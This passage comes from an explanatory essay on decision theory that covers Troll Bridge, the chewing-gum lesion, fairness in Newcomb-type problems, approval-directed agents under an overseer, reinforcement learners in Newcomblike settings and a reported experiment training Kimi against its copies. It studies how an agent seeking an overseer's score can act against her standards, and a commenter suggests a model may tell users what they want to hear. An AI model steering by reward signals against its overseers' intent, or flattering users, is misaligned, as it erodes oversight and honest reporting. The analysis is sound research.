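7. So if PA proves S, then S is true.
8. All this reasoning can take place within PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing brings +10, so the solver stays. Demski's version of the proof first assumes that the solver crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. The proof above avoids the problem by taking the steps in a different order.

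Demski objects to what the solver believes about crossing, not to its decision to stay. A solver that acts only on proof can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic. But it should be unsure whether the bridge would survive, and instead it has proved that the bridge would not. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something it could change by crossing.

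In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat traces the mistake to the third step, which he calls "causally backwards" because it reasons from the act to the search that caused it. In a causal model, imagining a different act means cutting the links between the act and its causes, and following only its effects. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to do the same with logical proofs, and this lack is also the main gap in FDT.

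Eisenstat devised the example to refute one attempt to fill this gap. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if a short proof shows that an act has some result, and it takes a much longer proof to show that it doesn't, then the act really would have that result. In Eisenstat's example, the short proof leads to the wrong result. Another of Eisenstat's counterexamples refuted a later version of the conjecture, described in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

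### When the solver can weigh risks

Demski gives a second version of the problem in which a solver that uses probabilities still stays instead of crossing, even though its logic is very likely consistent.

This version depends on the "chicken rule", under which the solver takes any act that it is certain it won't take. An EDT solver needs such a rule because an act's expected value, given that one takes it, is undefined when the act has probability zero. The rule also prevents a worse mistake. Suppose a program takes $5 if it can prove that it gets less than $5 if it takes $10, and takes $10 otherwise. If it had that proof, it would take the $5, and the statement "if the program takes $10, it gets less than $5" would be true simply because the program doesn't take $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the program takes the $5.

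With the chicken rule, a program that proved it wouldn't take the $10 would immediately take it, and the argument would fail. A consistent solver that follows the rule can never be certain what it will do, which is what the weak version of the ban on self-prediction requires.

In Demski's second version, the solver follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are equal. It is certain of anything its logic proves. The troll blows up the bridge only if the solver crosses under the chicken rule. S is again the statement that crossing brings −10.

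1. Suppose the solver's logic proves S, and the solver crosses.
2. The solver expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed for the expected value.
3. It must have crossed under the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists.
5. The solver is certain that crossing brings −10, so it stays.

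Demski's solver refuses to cross however small the loss from the explosion, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the worst outcome. Let p be the probability that a crossing would fall under the chicken rule. With a loss of 10, a solver that weighed the risk would value crossing at 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, and would cross if p were below 0.5. With a loss of only 0.000001, it would cross unless p were above about 0.9999999.

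Probabilities do help with some other difficulties that Löb's theorem creates. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that must trust their future selves. The theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that require proof that their actions will meet some standard, but not for agents that reason with probabilities.

The first argument assumes a solver that already knows everything its logic can prove. Demski thinks the result also holds for more realistic solvers, as long as they accept the proofs they find and eventually find this one. Such a solver might cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. Demski omits the proof for this case, so this claim is less secure than the other two.

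Crossing occasionally as an experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can count experimenting as a bad reason for crossing. A solver that learns only from experience, without logic, might then never learn to cross. But it would cross if it started optimistic enough, and Demski sees nothing wrong with avoiding a bridge that has exploded on every attempt. In Troll Bridge itself, by contrast, the solver can lose confidence in a bridge that has never exploded.

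### Is the solver reasoning badly?

One commenter on Demski's post thinks the first solver's reasoning is sane. To cross, the solver would first have to prove that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent solver can do. The bridge would therefore explode, so the solver should not cross.

Demski accepts this summary but compares the reasoning to a bad habit in chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, and so decides against it. Demski thinks the player should work out where the move leads before deciding what kind of player would make it.

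After some discussion, Demski concedes part of the point. People whose skill varies from day to day can reasonably treat a foolish-looking move as a sign that they will play badly. But this reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because they expect to play badly after making it.

The commenter's defence works for a solver that acts only on proof. Such a solver could not have crossed safely, and anyone who knew its program and saw it cross would rightly expect an explosion. The defence is much weaker for the solver that weighs risks. That solver's belief that the bridge would explode is true only because it holds that belief. If it ignored the proof, it could cross because the expected value favoured it, and the troll would not blow up the bridge.

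Gaifman's acyclicity principle would seem to exclude this reason for staying, because the reason depends on what choosing to cross would reveal about the chooser. But a program would need a way to recognise such reasons among its proofs. Another commenter suggested that the solver could stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the solver would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are least reliable. Giving up the chicken rule would bring back the program that takes $5 instead of $10, so that isn't an easy answer either.

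### The smoking lesion

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after the problem in which a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky prefers a version about chewing gum, because readers know that smoking does cause cancer. In his version, people with a certain gene are prone to fatal throat abscesses and also tend to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses.

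| Chance of dying of an abscess | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. But if 95% of chewers and 5% of other people have the gene, about 85% of chewers die of an abscess, compared with about 15% of the others. An EDT solver who doesn't know whether they have the gene will therefore avoid gum. CDT and FDT solvers will chew it, just as they would smoke in the original problem.

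Gibbard and Harper think Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky disagrees, because a CDT solver would resolve in advance to take one box but has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, since no resolution can change a gene.

The problem is analogous to Troll Bridge because, in both, an internal fault leads to the act and to the harm. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent solver crosses, and its inconsistency makes the troll blow up the bridge. The solver avoids the act in both problems because the act would be evidence of the fault. Demski concludes that proof-based solvers work much like EDT solvers. They assume they have taken an act, as if they had observed it, and work out what follows.

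The gum problem and the probabilistic Troll Bridge differ in where the evidence comes from. The gene and gum chewing are correlated for biological reasons, regardless of what anyone thinks about them. In Troll Bridge, crossing is bad news only because the solver has ruled out every good motive for crossing. The usual defence of EDT is that people who notice a craving for gum already have the bad news, so they learn nothing more from chewing. Demski has defended EDT against objections like the chess example, but says those defences fail against Troll Bridge.

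### What makes a test fair

In the chewing-gum problem, people who avoid gum live longer on average, but not because they make better decisions. A fair comparison of decision theories has to exclude such advantages. Yudkowsky classifies problems by which facts about the solver determine the payoff.

| The payoff depends on | Yudkowsky's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the solver has already taken | Action-determined | A shopkeeper who waits for payment |
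| The decision the solver makes, including when someone predicts it | Decision-determined | Newcomb's problem |
| The procedure behind the decision | Not decision-determined | A predictor who leaves the box empty for followers of one theory |

CDT solvers do as well as anyone can on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky argues that the wider class of decision-determined problems is also fair, because everyone who makes the same decision faces the same payoffs, whatever their reasons. Someone who always takes the alphabetically first option can win the million dollars in Newcomb's problem if the options are called "one box" and "two boxes". Nozick's original version isn't quite fair by this standard, because the predictor leaves the box empty for people who decide by tossing a coin.

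A record of past payoffs can't show that a problem is fair. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. But everyone who took B happened to have a gene that made it worse for them, and B would have made anyone without that gene ill for only a day. To tell whether a problem is decision-determined, one has to know how it produces the payoffs.

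Defenders of CDT could object that good decisions should be judged by their effects, and that rewarding a predicted decision is as arbitrary as rewarding the belief that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver wants payment and has no interest in rewarding irrationality. Real people can also guess one another's intentions to some extent. But Yudkowsky admits that real cases are not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others who would make the same decision.

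jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, draws the line elsewhere and suspects that any problem in which others have a copy of the solver is unfair. A commenter replies that calling a problem unfair mainly helps to decide what to give up. Doing badly in situations that never arise is a good trade for doing better in situations that do.

The first version of Troll Bridge is fair by Yudkowsky's definition. The story mentions bad reasons, but the payoff depends only on whether the solver crosses and whether PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, a program that always crosses gets +10. The probabilistic version isn't fair, because the troll checks which rule led the solver to cross. However, Demski doesn't use it to compare winnings. The troll's standard for a bad reason is meant to be one that supporters of the theory being tested would share, but some supporters of proof-based decision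 theory reject it because they think the solver really can control whether PA is consistent.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers object that two-boxers claim to be rational but leave with a thousand dollars instead of a million. The philosopher David Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance to take the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people and the box was already empty when they chose.

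Lewis had hoped one-boxers would at least agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that they needn't. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Let x be the solver's probability that the million is there given one-boxing, and y the probability given two-boxing. EDT favours one-boxing if x > y + 0.001.

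- If x is lower than that, one-boxing is irrational and earns the million. But then x is close to 1 and y is close to 0.
- If x is higher, two-boxing is irrational and earns the million. But then x is close to 0 and y is close to 1.
- If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. But then x and y are both 0.

Every case is self-contradictory, so no solver can believe the announcement. As with Adam, expecting a reward for a choice makes that choice rational. But a predictor can openly reward choices that are irrational under CDT, because CDT doesn't factor in what a choice indicates about the box. Lewis concludes that the argument ends in a standoff.

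James Joyce presents the two-boxer's side through a character called Rachel, who envies Irene, a one-boxer. Rachel wishes she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million, but she still thinks that people of either type should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky replies that being Irene's type requires only deciding as Irene does.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) shows more exactly where the two sides disagree. The stakes are $1,000,000 and an extra $10,000, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Over many rounds, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue thinks this comparison is fair because both face the same choice. The two-boxer thinks a fair comparison also requires that both have the same amount of money in front of them. A one-boxer who found the million only as often as two-boxers do would average $100,000,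 and a two-boxer who found it as often as one-boxers do would average $910,000. As in the favour game, the one-boxer lets the observer's opinion change with the choice, and the two-boxer holds it fixed.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends two-boxing with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, one-boxers will be richer, even though they give up $1,000 each time. Yudkowsky could answer that one-boxing wouldn't help anyone with green eyes, whereas in Newcomb's problem anyone who decides to one-box gains by it. Wells thinks the cases are alike, because whatever the predictor detected in the brain is as fixed as eye colour by the time the solver chooses.

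Wells also uses the argument against EDT, in a problem where everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The solver can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the solver will pay and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", off if it holds the bill and the forecast is "pay", and random otherwise. The solver can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

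If the predictor is perfect, an EDT solver who looks at the light assigns these values:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying looks better whether the light is on or off, because it is good news about the contents. But the coin lands independently of the solver's choice, so a solver who always pays loses $2,000 on average. An EDT solver who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A CDT solver looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of the cheque, so EDT solvers can't blame their losses on a lack of opportunity. An FDT solver also gains $1,000 on average, since taking the box for free is the best rule whatever the light shows. Wells's argument therefore counts against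 EDT rather than against one-boxing.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) agrees that one-boxing doesn't vindicate EDT, arguing that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't generalise. In the transparent version, nearly everyone who finds a million dollars in an open box is the kind of person who will leave the extra thousand, yet EDT recommends taking it. If decision theories are judged by how rich their followers become, EDT fails in this version just as CDT does in the original.

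Theorists who take Greene's success-first approach look for decision theories that make their followers successful, and measure that success under idealised conditions, rather than starting from a view about which kind of expected value is correct. According to a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, most contributors think rationality applies first to individual choices, while Greene explores the view that it applies first to dispositions to choose. Greene's earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), likewise questions the special status that standard theories give to the moment of decision.

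This approach gives weight to the one-boxer's complaint without relying on EDT, though two-boxers can still distinguish rational dispositions from rational acts. Its proponents also need a way to decide which problems count, because a theory that succeeds in one set of problems may fail in another.

### A predictor that simulates one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes problems that are hard for TDT, the forerunner of FDT, even though they seem as fair as Newcomb's problem. In Problem 1, the predictor tells the solver that it has already simulated a TDT solver facing the same problem. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated solver took one box, and nothing if it took both. The other box contains $1,000 as usual.

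A TDT solver knows that the simulated solver will decide as it does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the simulated solver took one box, so they take both and get $1,001,000. If the smaller prize were nearly a million dollars, they would get almost twice as much as the TDT solver.

In Problem 2, the solver must pick one of ten boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT solver is least likely to pick, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A TDT solver does best by picking at random, which puts the money in box 1 and gives the solver a 10% chance of finding it. Everyone else can work this out and pick box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT solver's chance arbitrarily small.

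The predictor never asks which theory the real solver follows. It only runs a simulation and lets the solver choose, so both problems appear to meet Yudkowsky's standard. Several commenters thought they were unfair all the same. From the TDT solver's point of view, the payoffs in Problem 1 depend on who is choosing:

| | TDT solver | Any other solver |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
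| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two solvers who make the same decision can therefore get different amounts, which Yudkowsky's idea of fairness was meant to rule out. His definition depends only on which facts about the solver the problem mentions, so it doesn't exclude this problem, which mentions the simulated solver instead.

Another variant is harder to dismiss as unfair. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT solver or a TDT solver, and fills the box if the simulated solver takes one box. The CDT solver takes both boxes and the TDT solver takes one, so the box is full half the time. CDT solvers average $501,000 and TDT solvers $500,000, although both had the same chance of being simulated. These are the average winnings for followers of either theory:

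| | Followers of the other theory take one box | Followers of the other theory take both |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of this theory take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Followers of this theory take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Each group would earn $499,000 more by taking one box, whatever the other group does. CDT solvers earn more than TDT solvers only because the TDT solvers' choice fills the box for them half the time. The CDT solvers' own choice leaves it empty the other half. As a commenter pointed out, the best result available to a solver need not be the best result that anyone gets. Earning more than another solver is therefore weak evidence of having chosen better.

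That defence of TDT resembles Rachel's defence of CDT, since both rest on the claim that the larger sum was never available to the agent. They differ over what would have happened if the solver had chosen otherwise. Under TDT, a solver who took both boxes in Problem 1 would find the opaque box empty, because the simulated solver would also have taken both. A two-boxer would say that the box is already full and that the TDT solver is leaving $1,000 behind.

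TDT also fails one of Yudkowsky's own tests in Problem 1. He objects to CDT because solvers who expect Newcomb's problem would want to follow another theory. A TDT solver who expected Problem 1, and who knew that the predictor would simulate a TDT solver anyway, would want to switch too. Even a harmless difference, such as a comment in the solver's program that was missing from the simulated one, might let the solver tell that it wasn't the simulation and take both boxes. But solvers who treated such differences as important might also stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma.

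Anyone can build a version of Problem 2 against any theory by simulating its followers and putting the money in the option they are least likely to choose. So no theory's followers can earn the most in every such problem. A success-first comparison has to weight some problems more than others, for example by how often solvers are likely to meet them.

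## An agent that seeks an overseer's score

Unlike a predictor, an overseer can wait until the solver has chosen, so her score can be just one of the act's effects. The puzzle still arises if she wants the score to reflect how much good the act did but can't see the results. She must then estimate them from the act, and in a Newcomb-type problem there are two ways to do that.

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) works out how an agent will behave under such an overseer. An approval-directed agent, an idea Oesterheld takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, chooses whatever act it expects to score highest, instead of trying to bring about some state of the world. Unlike an observer who rewards only kindness, this overseer doesn't mind that the agent acts for the reward. Oesterheld means the model to represent reinforcement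 learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The overseer is then the rule that assigns those rewards. Overseers also exist outside computing, such as voters who reward or punish a government for its record.

### The causal graph and the four formulas

Oesterheld sets out the problem as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has five variables:

- A is the agent's act.
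- H is the history of the world. Part of it, the act's causal past, may influence the act, and the act may influence another part, its causal future.
- O is what the overseer observes of the world. Any part of H may influence it.
- K is private information the overseer has about how to set the score.
- R is the score, which the overseer bases on A, O and K.

In Newcomb's problem, the causal past includes whatever the predictor examined. This connects the act to the money in the opaque box, although the act does not affect that money.

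Let U be the value of the outcome to the agent's designer, which in Newcomb's problem is the number of dollars. The overseer tries to estimate U, and the agent tries to maximise R. Each can do so in an evidential or a causal way. Leaving out K, which is independent of the act, the formulas are:

- An evidential overseer scores act a at E[U | a, o], the expected value of U given the act and the observation o.
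- A causal overseer scores it at E[U | do(a), o].
- An evidential agent values the act at E[R | a].
- A causal agent values it at E[R | do(a)].

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone outside the model sets the act to a, so the act carries no information about its causes.

### Newcomb's problem with an overseer

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and someone spends the winnings on the designer's goals without telling the overseer the amount. The overseer sees only which boxes the agent took.

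An evidential overseer scores each choice at the agent's expected winnings given that choice, which are 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. A CDT agent that knows this will take one box. It still believes its choice can't affect what is in the box, but its choice does affect the score.

A causal overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

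If the overseer counts the money before setting the score, both kinds of overseer give a score equal to the amount they counted. The agent then faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

This gives eight combinations:

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
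| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

The agent's theory settles the choice when the overseer sees the outcome, and the overseer's theory settles it when she sees only the act.

### Why this holds in general

Oesterheld's proof relies on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of the estimates one might hold after learning more equals the estimate one holds now. When the overseer sees enough of the outcome, the argument runs as follows:

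1. Once the overseer knows o, the act tells her nothing more about U. The estimates E[U | a, o] and E[U | do(a), o] are therefore both equal to E[U | o].
2. The agent doesn't know o when it chooses, so it averages the score over the observations the overseer might make.
3. An EDT agent weights each observation by P(o | a), and by the law of total expectation the average is E[U | a].
4. A CDT agent weights it by P(o | do(a)), and the average is E[U | do(a)].

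When the overseer sees only the act, the argument is different:

1. The score depends only on the act and on the private information K, which is independent of the act.
2. The act and the score are therefore connected only through the act's effect on the score, and E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. CDT and EDT agents value every act alike.
3. If the overseer is evidential, that value is E[U | a]. If she is causal, it is E[U | do(a)].

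Most real overseers fall between these extremes. Suppose the overseer sees the money with probability s and otherwise sees only the choice. A CDT agent with an evidential overseer loses 1,000 by one-boxing if the overseer sees the money and gains 799,000 if she doesn't, so it takes one box unless s is above 0.99875. An EDT agent with a causal overseer gains 799,000 by one-boxing if the overseer sees the money and loses 1,000 if she doesn't, so it takes one box whenever s is above 0.00125. With these sums, a little evidential reasoning by either the agent or the overseer is enough for one-boxing. For mixed cases, Oesterheld advises giving the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

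### Accurate scores and good incentives

If a causal overseer sees only the choice, scoring it accurately will lead an agent that seeks her score to choose wrongly by her own standards. An evidential overseer doesn't have this problem. CDT is a theory of what to choose, and its defenders agree with everyone else about what to believe once the choice has been made. So if the agent takes one box, a causal overseer will think that it probably left with a million dollars. Her most accurate score is 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. An agent that knows she scores this way will take one box, although she thinks it should take both.

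She can get the agent to take both boxes by scoring with do(a) instead, but then she has to give scores she doesn't believe. If she thought beforehand that the box was equally likely to be full or empty, she must score one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. Once she has seen the choice, her own estimate differs from the score by 400,000 either way. Oesterheld thinks she would arguably prefer the inaccurate scores, because she mainly wants the agent to choose well.

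The conflict is milder if the overseer is certain the agent will take both boxes. She then thinks the opaque box has only a 10% chance of being full, so she scores one-boxing at 100,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The score for two-boxing is accurate, and she never has to give the false score for one-boxing. But an agent that is still learning will sometimes take one box to find out what happens, and then receive a score 800,000 below what she believes it earned.

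According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, one advantage of approval-directed agents is that designers don't have to commit to a particular decision theory. Oesterheld's results show that designers can leave that judgement to the overseer only if she sets the score before she learns anything new about the world. Once she sees results, the agent's own decision theory starts to matter. Scoring without seeing results makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. The overseer must also still choose between the two formulas, which means taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

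### What the model assumes

The proof depends on several simplifications:

- The agent makes one decision. This can be the choice of a policy for a whole series of situations, but the model does not cover an agent and an overseer who respond to each other over time.
- The agent already has a model of the world, so the proof says nothing about how it learns.
- The overseer knows everything the agent knows. If the agent had private evidence that the predictor had made a mistake, her scores would not reflect it.
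- The score estimates the value of states of the world. An overseer who rewards obedience to a rule, whatever its results, is outside the model.
- The act and the rest of the world depend on each other only through causes.

The last assumption excludes exact copies. Because two copies of a program run the same computation, their outputs match even after we account for every cause they share, and an ordinary causal graph can't represent this. Oesterheld suggests adding the computation to the graph as a common cause of both outputs, much as Yudkowsky does in timeless decision theory. The proofs would then still hold, but CDT might recommend different acts. Oesterheld also expects the results to hold if the graph includes non-causal links, but the proofs don't cover that case.

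The proof is also hard to extend to theories that don't maximise some form of expected utility, because the law of total expectation would no longer apply. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes the learning programs people build.

### What learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) addresses that last question for value-based learners, a common family. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each act, revises its estimates with experience, and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. In the usual theory, rewards depend on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards can also depend directly on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

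Their everyday example is a self-driving car whose makers test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving gets better results. But once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people cut in front of them, so journeys take longer than the test suggested and some of the safety benefit disappears.

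In one version of Newcomb's problem, an opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and a second box holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's probability p of taking only the opaque box, and puts 10 in that box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. A learner that tries both acts finds that two-boxing earns 5 more on average for any p, so it two-boxes more often. But this lowers p, and the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls from 10 to 5 as p falls from 1 to 0.

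Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy uses is a best act given that the learner is following it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Ratifiability is the same test as the first condition for a psychological Nash equilibrium, which compares acts while holding the observer's expectations fixed. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that stopped taking both boxes early on could settle on one-boxing, because it would never learn that the second box adds 5.

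The result also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which the reward depends only on the act. The learner will then find from its records that one-boxing earns a higher reward, and it will take one box, like Gaifman's experienced player. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can make random choices that even someone who has read its code can't foresee.

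Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death knows the traveller's policy, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching which city it favours. Another type of learner chooses acts at random, favouring those with higher estimates more and more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. It reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as this favouring strengthened slowly enough.

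They also prove that even this more flexible learner never settles in one specially built problem with three acts. Experiments with rock-paper-scissors suggest that the same can happen in a simple game. The opponent copied the learner's probabilities, and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learners moved from one favourite act to another, and these cycles grew longer and longer for learners that nearly always took the act with the highest estimate.

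### Training Kimi against its copies

The 2021 proofs cover only value-based learners, and companies train language models with other methods. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment on a language model, Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experiment tested whether rewarding a model for how it acts would also change which decision theory it endorses.

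Kimi received 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma against another copy of itself. In one, two stallholders each choose whether to keep their price or cut it. In others, the model writes a haiku or names a colour, and the score depends on whether the haiku mentions a river or the colour is warm. In the basic version, mutual cooperation earns each copy 1 point and mutual defection earns 0. If only one copy defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Some prompts raised the reward for defecting alone to 10. None of the prompts mentioned prisoners, twins or decision theory, but Kimi reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

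For each prompt, Kimi made 16 attempts. The experimenters scored each attempt by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90% of the attempts in a very large group cooperate. A cooperator earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and a defector earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the group's average is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more common, which lowers the group's average. One explanation the experimenters offer is that training improves a model's results against a fixed opponent, but the actual opponent gets worse along with the model.

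At the start of training and again halfway through, Kimi reasoned in the market-stall problem that an identical copy would match its choice, and held its price. By the end, after 70 steps, it still noted that a copy ran the other stall, but decided that slashing its price was better whatever the copy did.

The experimenters then asked Kimi an open question about which decision theory is correct. Across 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. They also tested it on DTBench, which has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, about Newcomb-type problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and the other 130 test a model's attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

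The evidence that the change extends to abstract opinions comes mostly from the open question. Only 3 of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT were to abstract questions, as were both answers that moved towards EDT, so the net change on those questions was one answer. Another item on the benchmark mentions a survey in which users of the forum LessWrong overwhelmingly favoured one-boxing, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. In repeated sampling, Kimi chose CDT clearly more often after training, but still only 25.4% of the time, up from 11.8%.

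An EDT agent can defect against a copy of itself, so defection is not in itself a sign of CDT. An EDT agent cooperates only if its choice is strong enough evidence about what the copy will do. If it already knows exactly how often it cooperates, its choice gives it no new evidence, and it defects. If it instead considers every rate of cooperation between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance that the copy cooperates is two-thirds if the agent cooperates and one-third if it defects. Cooperating is then worth a third of a point and defecting two-thirds, so the agent still defects. This is close to Eells's argument that EDT agents who know themselves well will take both boxes.

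Commenters on the experiment disagreed about how surprising the result was. Several pointed out that rewarding a model for doing better than its peers was bound to teach it to defect. The experimenters agreed, and said they were interested in the change in the theory Kimi endorsed. Another commenter doubted that a model has a settled opinion to report, because it may give the answer it predicts the user wants to hear.

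The experimenters say they designed the training to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. More capable models have so far tended to favour CDT less. When the experimenters asked two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for their favourite theory, both named FDT every time in 100 samples. A commenter who helped develop DTBench takes the trend away from CDT as evidence that companies don't yet do much training of the kind that would favour it.

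### Rewarding policies instead of acts

The result of training depends on how the designers assign the reward. If they gave each copy the pair's combined score, mutual cooperation would earn 2, one-sided defection 1 and mutual defection 0, so training would favour cooperation. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suggested another method, in which designers make many slightly altered versions of a model, let each play against its own copies, and keep the versions that score best. A version that cooperates more would tend to meet more cooperation. This method compares whole policies, so it can reward one-boxing in cases where comparing acts under a fixed policy rewards two-boxing.

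Designers can also build an agent that treats its own act as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases its learning agents on a form of EDT for sequential decisions. One reason is that this allows kinds of cooperation that CDT rules out. Another is that current AI models estimate what is likely to follow a given sequence of events, so they can easily be used to estimate what an act indicates, but not what would happen if someone intervened to change it.

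*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a more cautious design. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them, while an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected result across those hypotheses.

In the Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts its choice with accuracy α. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the chance that the box is full is p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. With α at 0.9, the policy earns 2 + 7p dollars on average, so the agent does best by always taking only the opaque box. The agent did this whenever α was above 0.55 and took both boxes when α was lower.

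The experimenters had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this test, and its caution seems to have played no part. The agent took one box because it compared policies and let the prediction change with them. An EDT agent would have made the same choice, so the test can't support the experimenters' claim that their agent one-boxes for a better reason.

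A separate experiment, with no predictor, shows when the caution helps. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gave a higher reward occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short of the best possible policy by a median of 9.6 points. A Bayesian agent that assumed a 1% chance of a risky world fell short by 609.6, but one with the right probability matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability.

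## Not knowing whether one is the observer's simulation

A predictor could predict a solver's choice by building a copy of the solver, putting it in front of a copy of the boxes, and watching. If the copy thinks and feels as the solver does, it also believes it is the solver, so anyone who faces the boxes and knows how the predictor works has to wonder whether they are the copy. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. It matters for Newcomb's problem because the copy chooses before the predictor fills the opaque box. A copy that takes only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the million there, so even a CDT solver may have a reason to one-box.

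In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2005 that solvers don't know whether they are the observer's simulation, as a way to take the million while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. Solvers can't find out by pinching themselves, he points out, because the simulation will do the same and feel the same pinch.

### A causal reason to take one box

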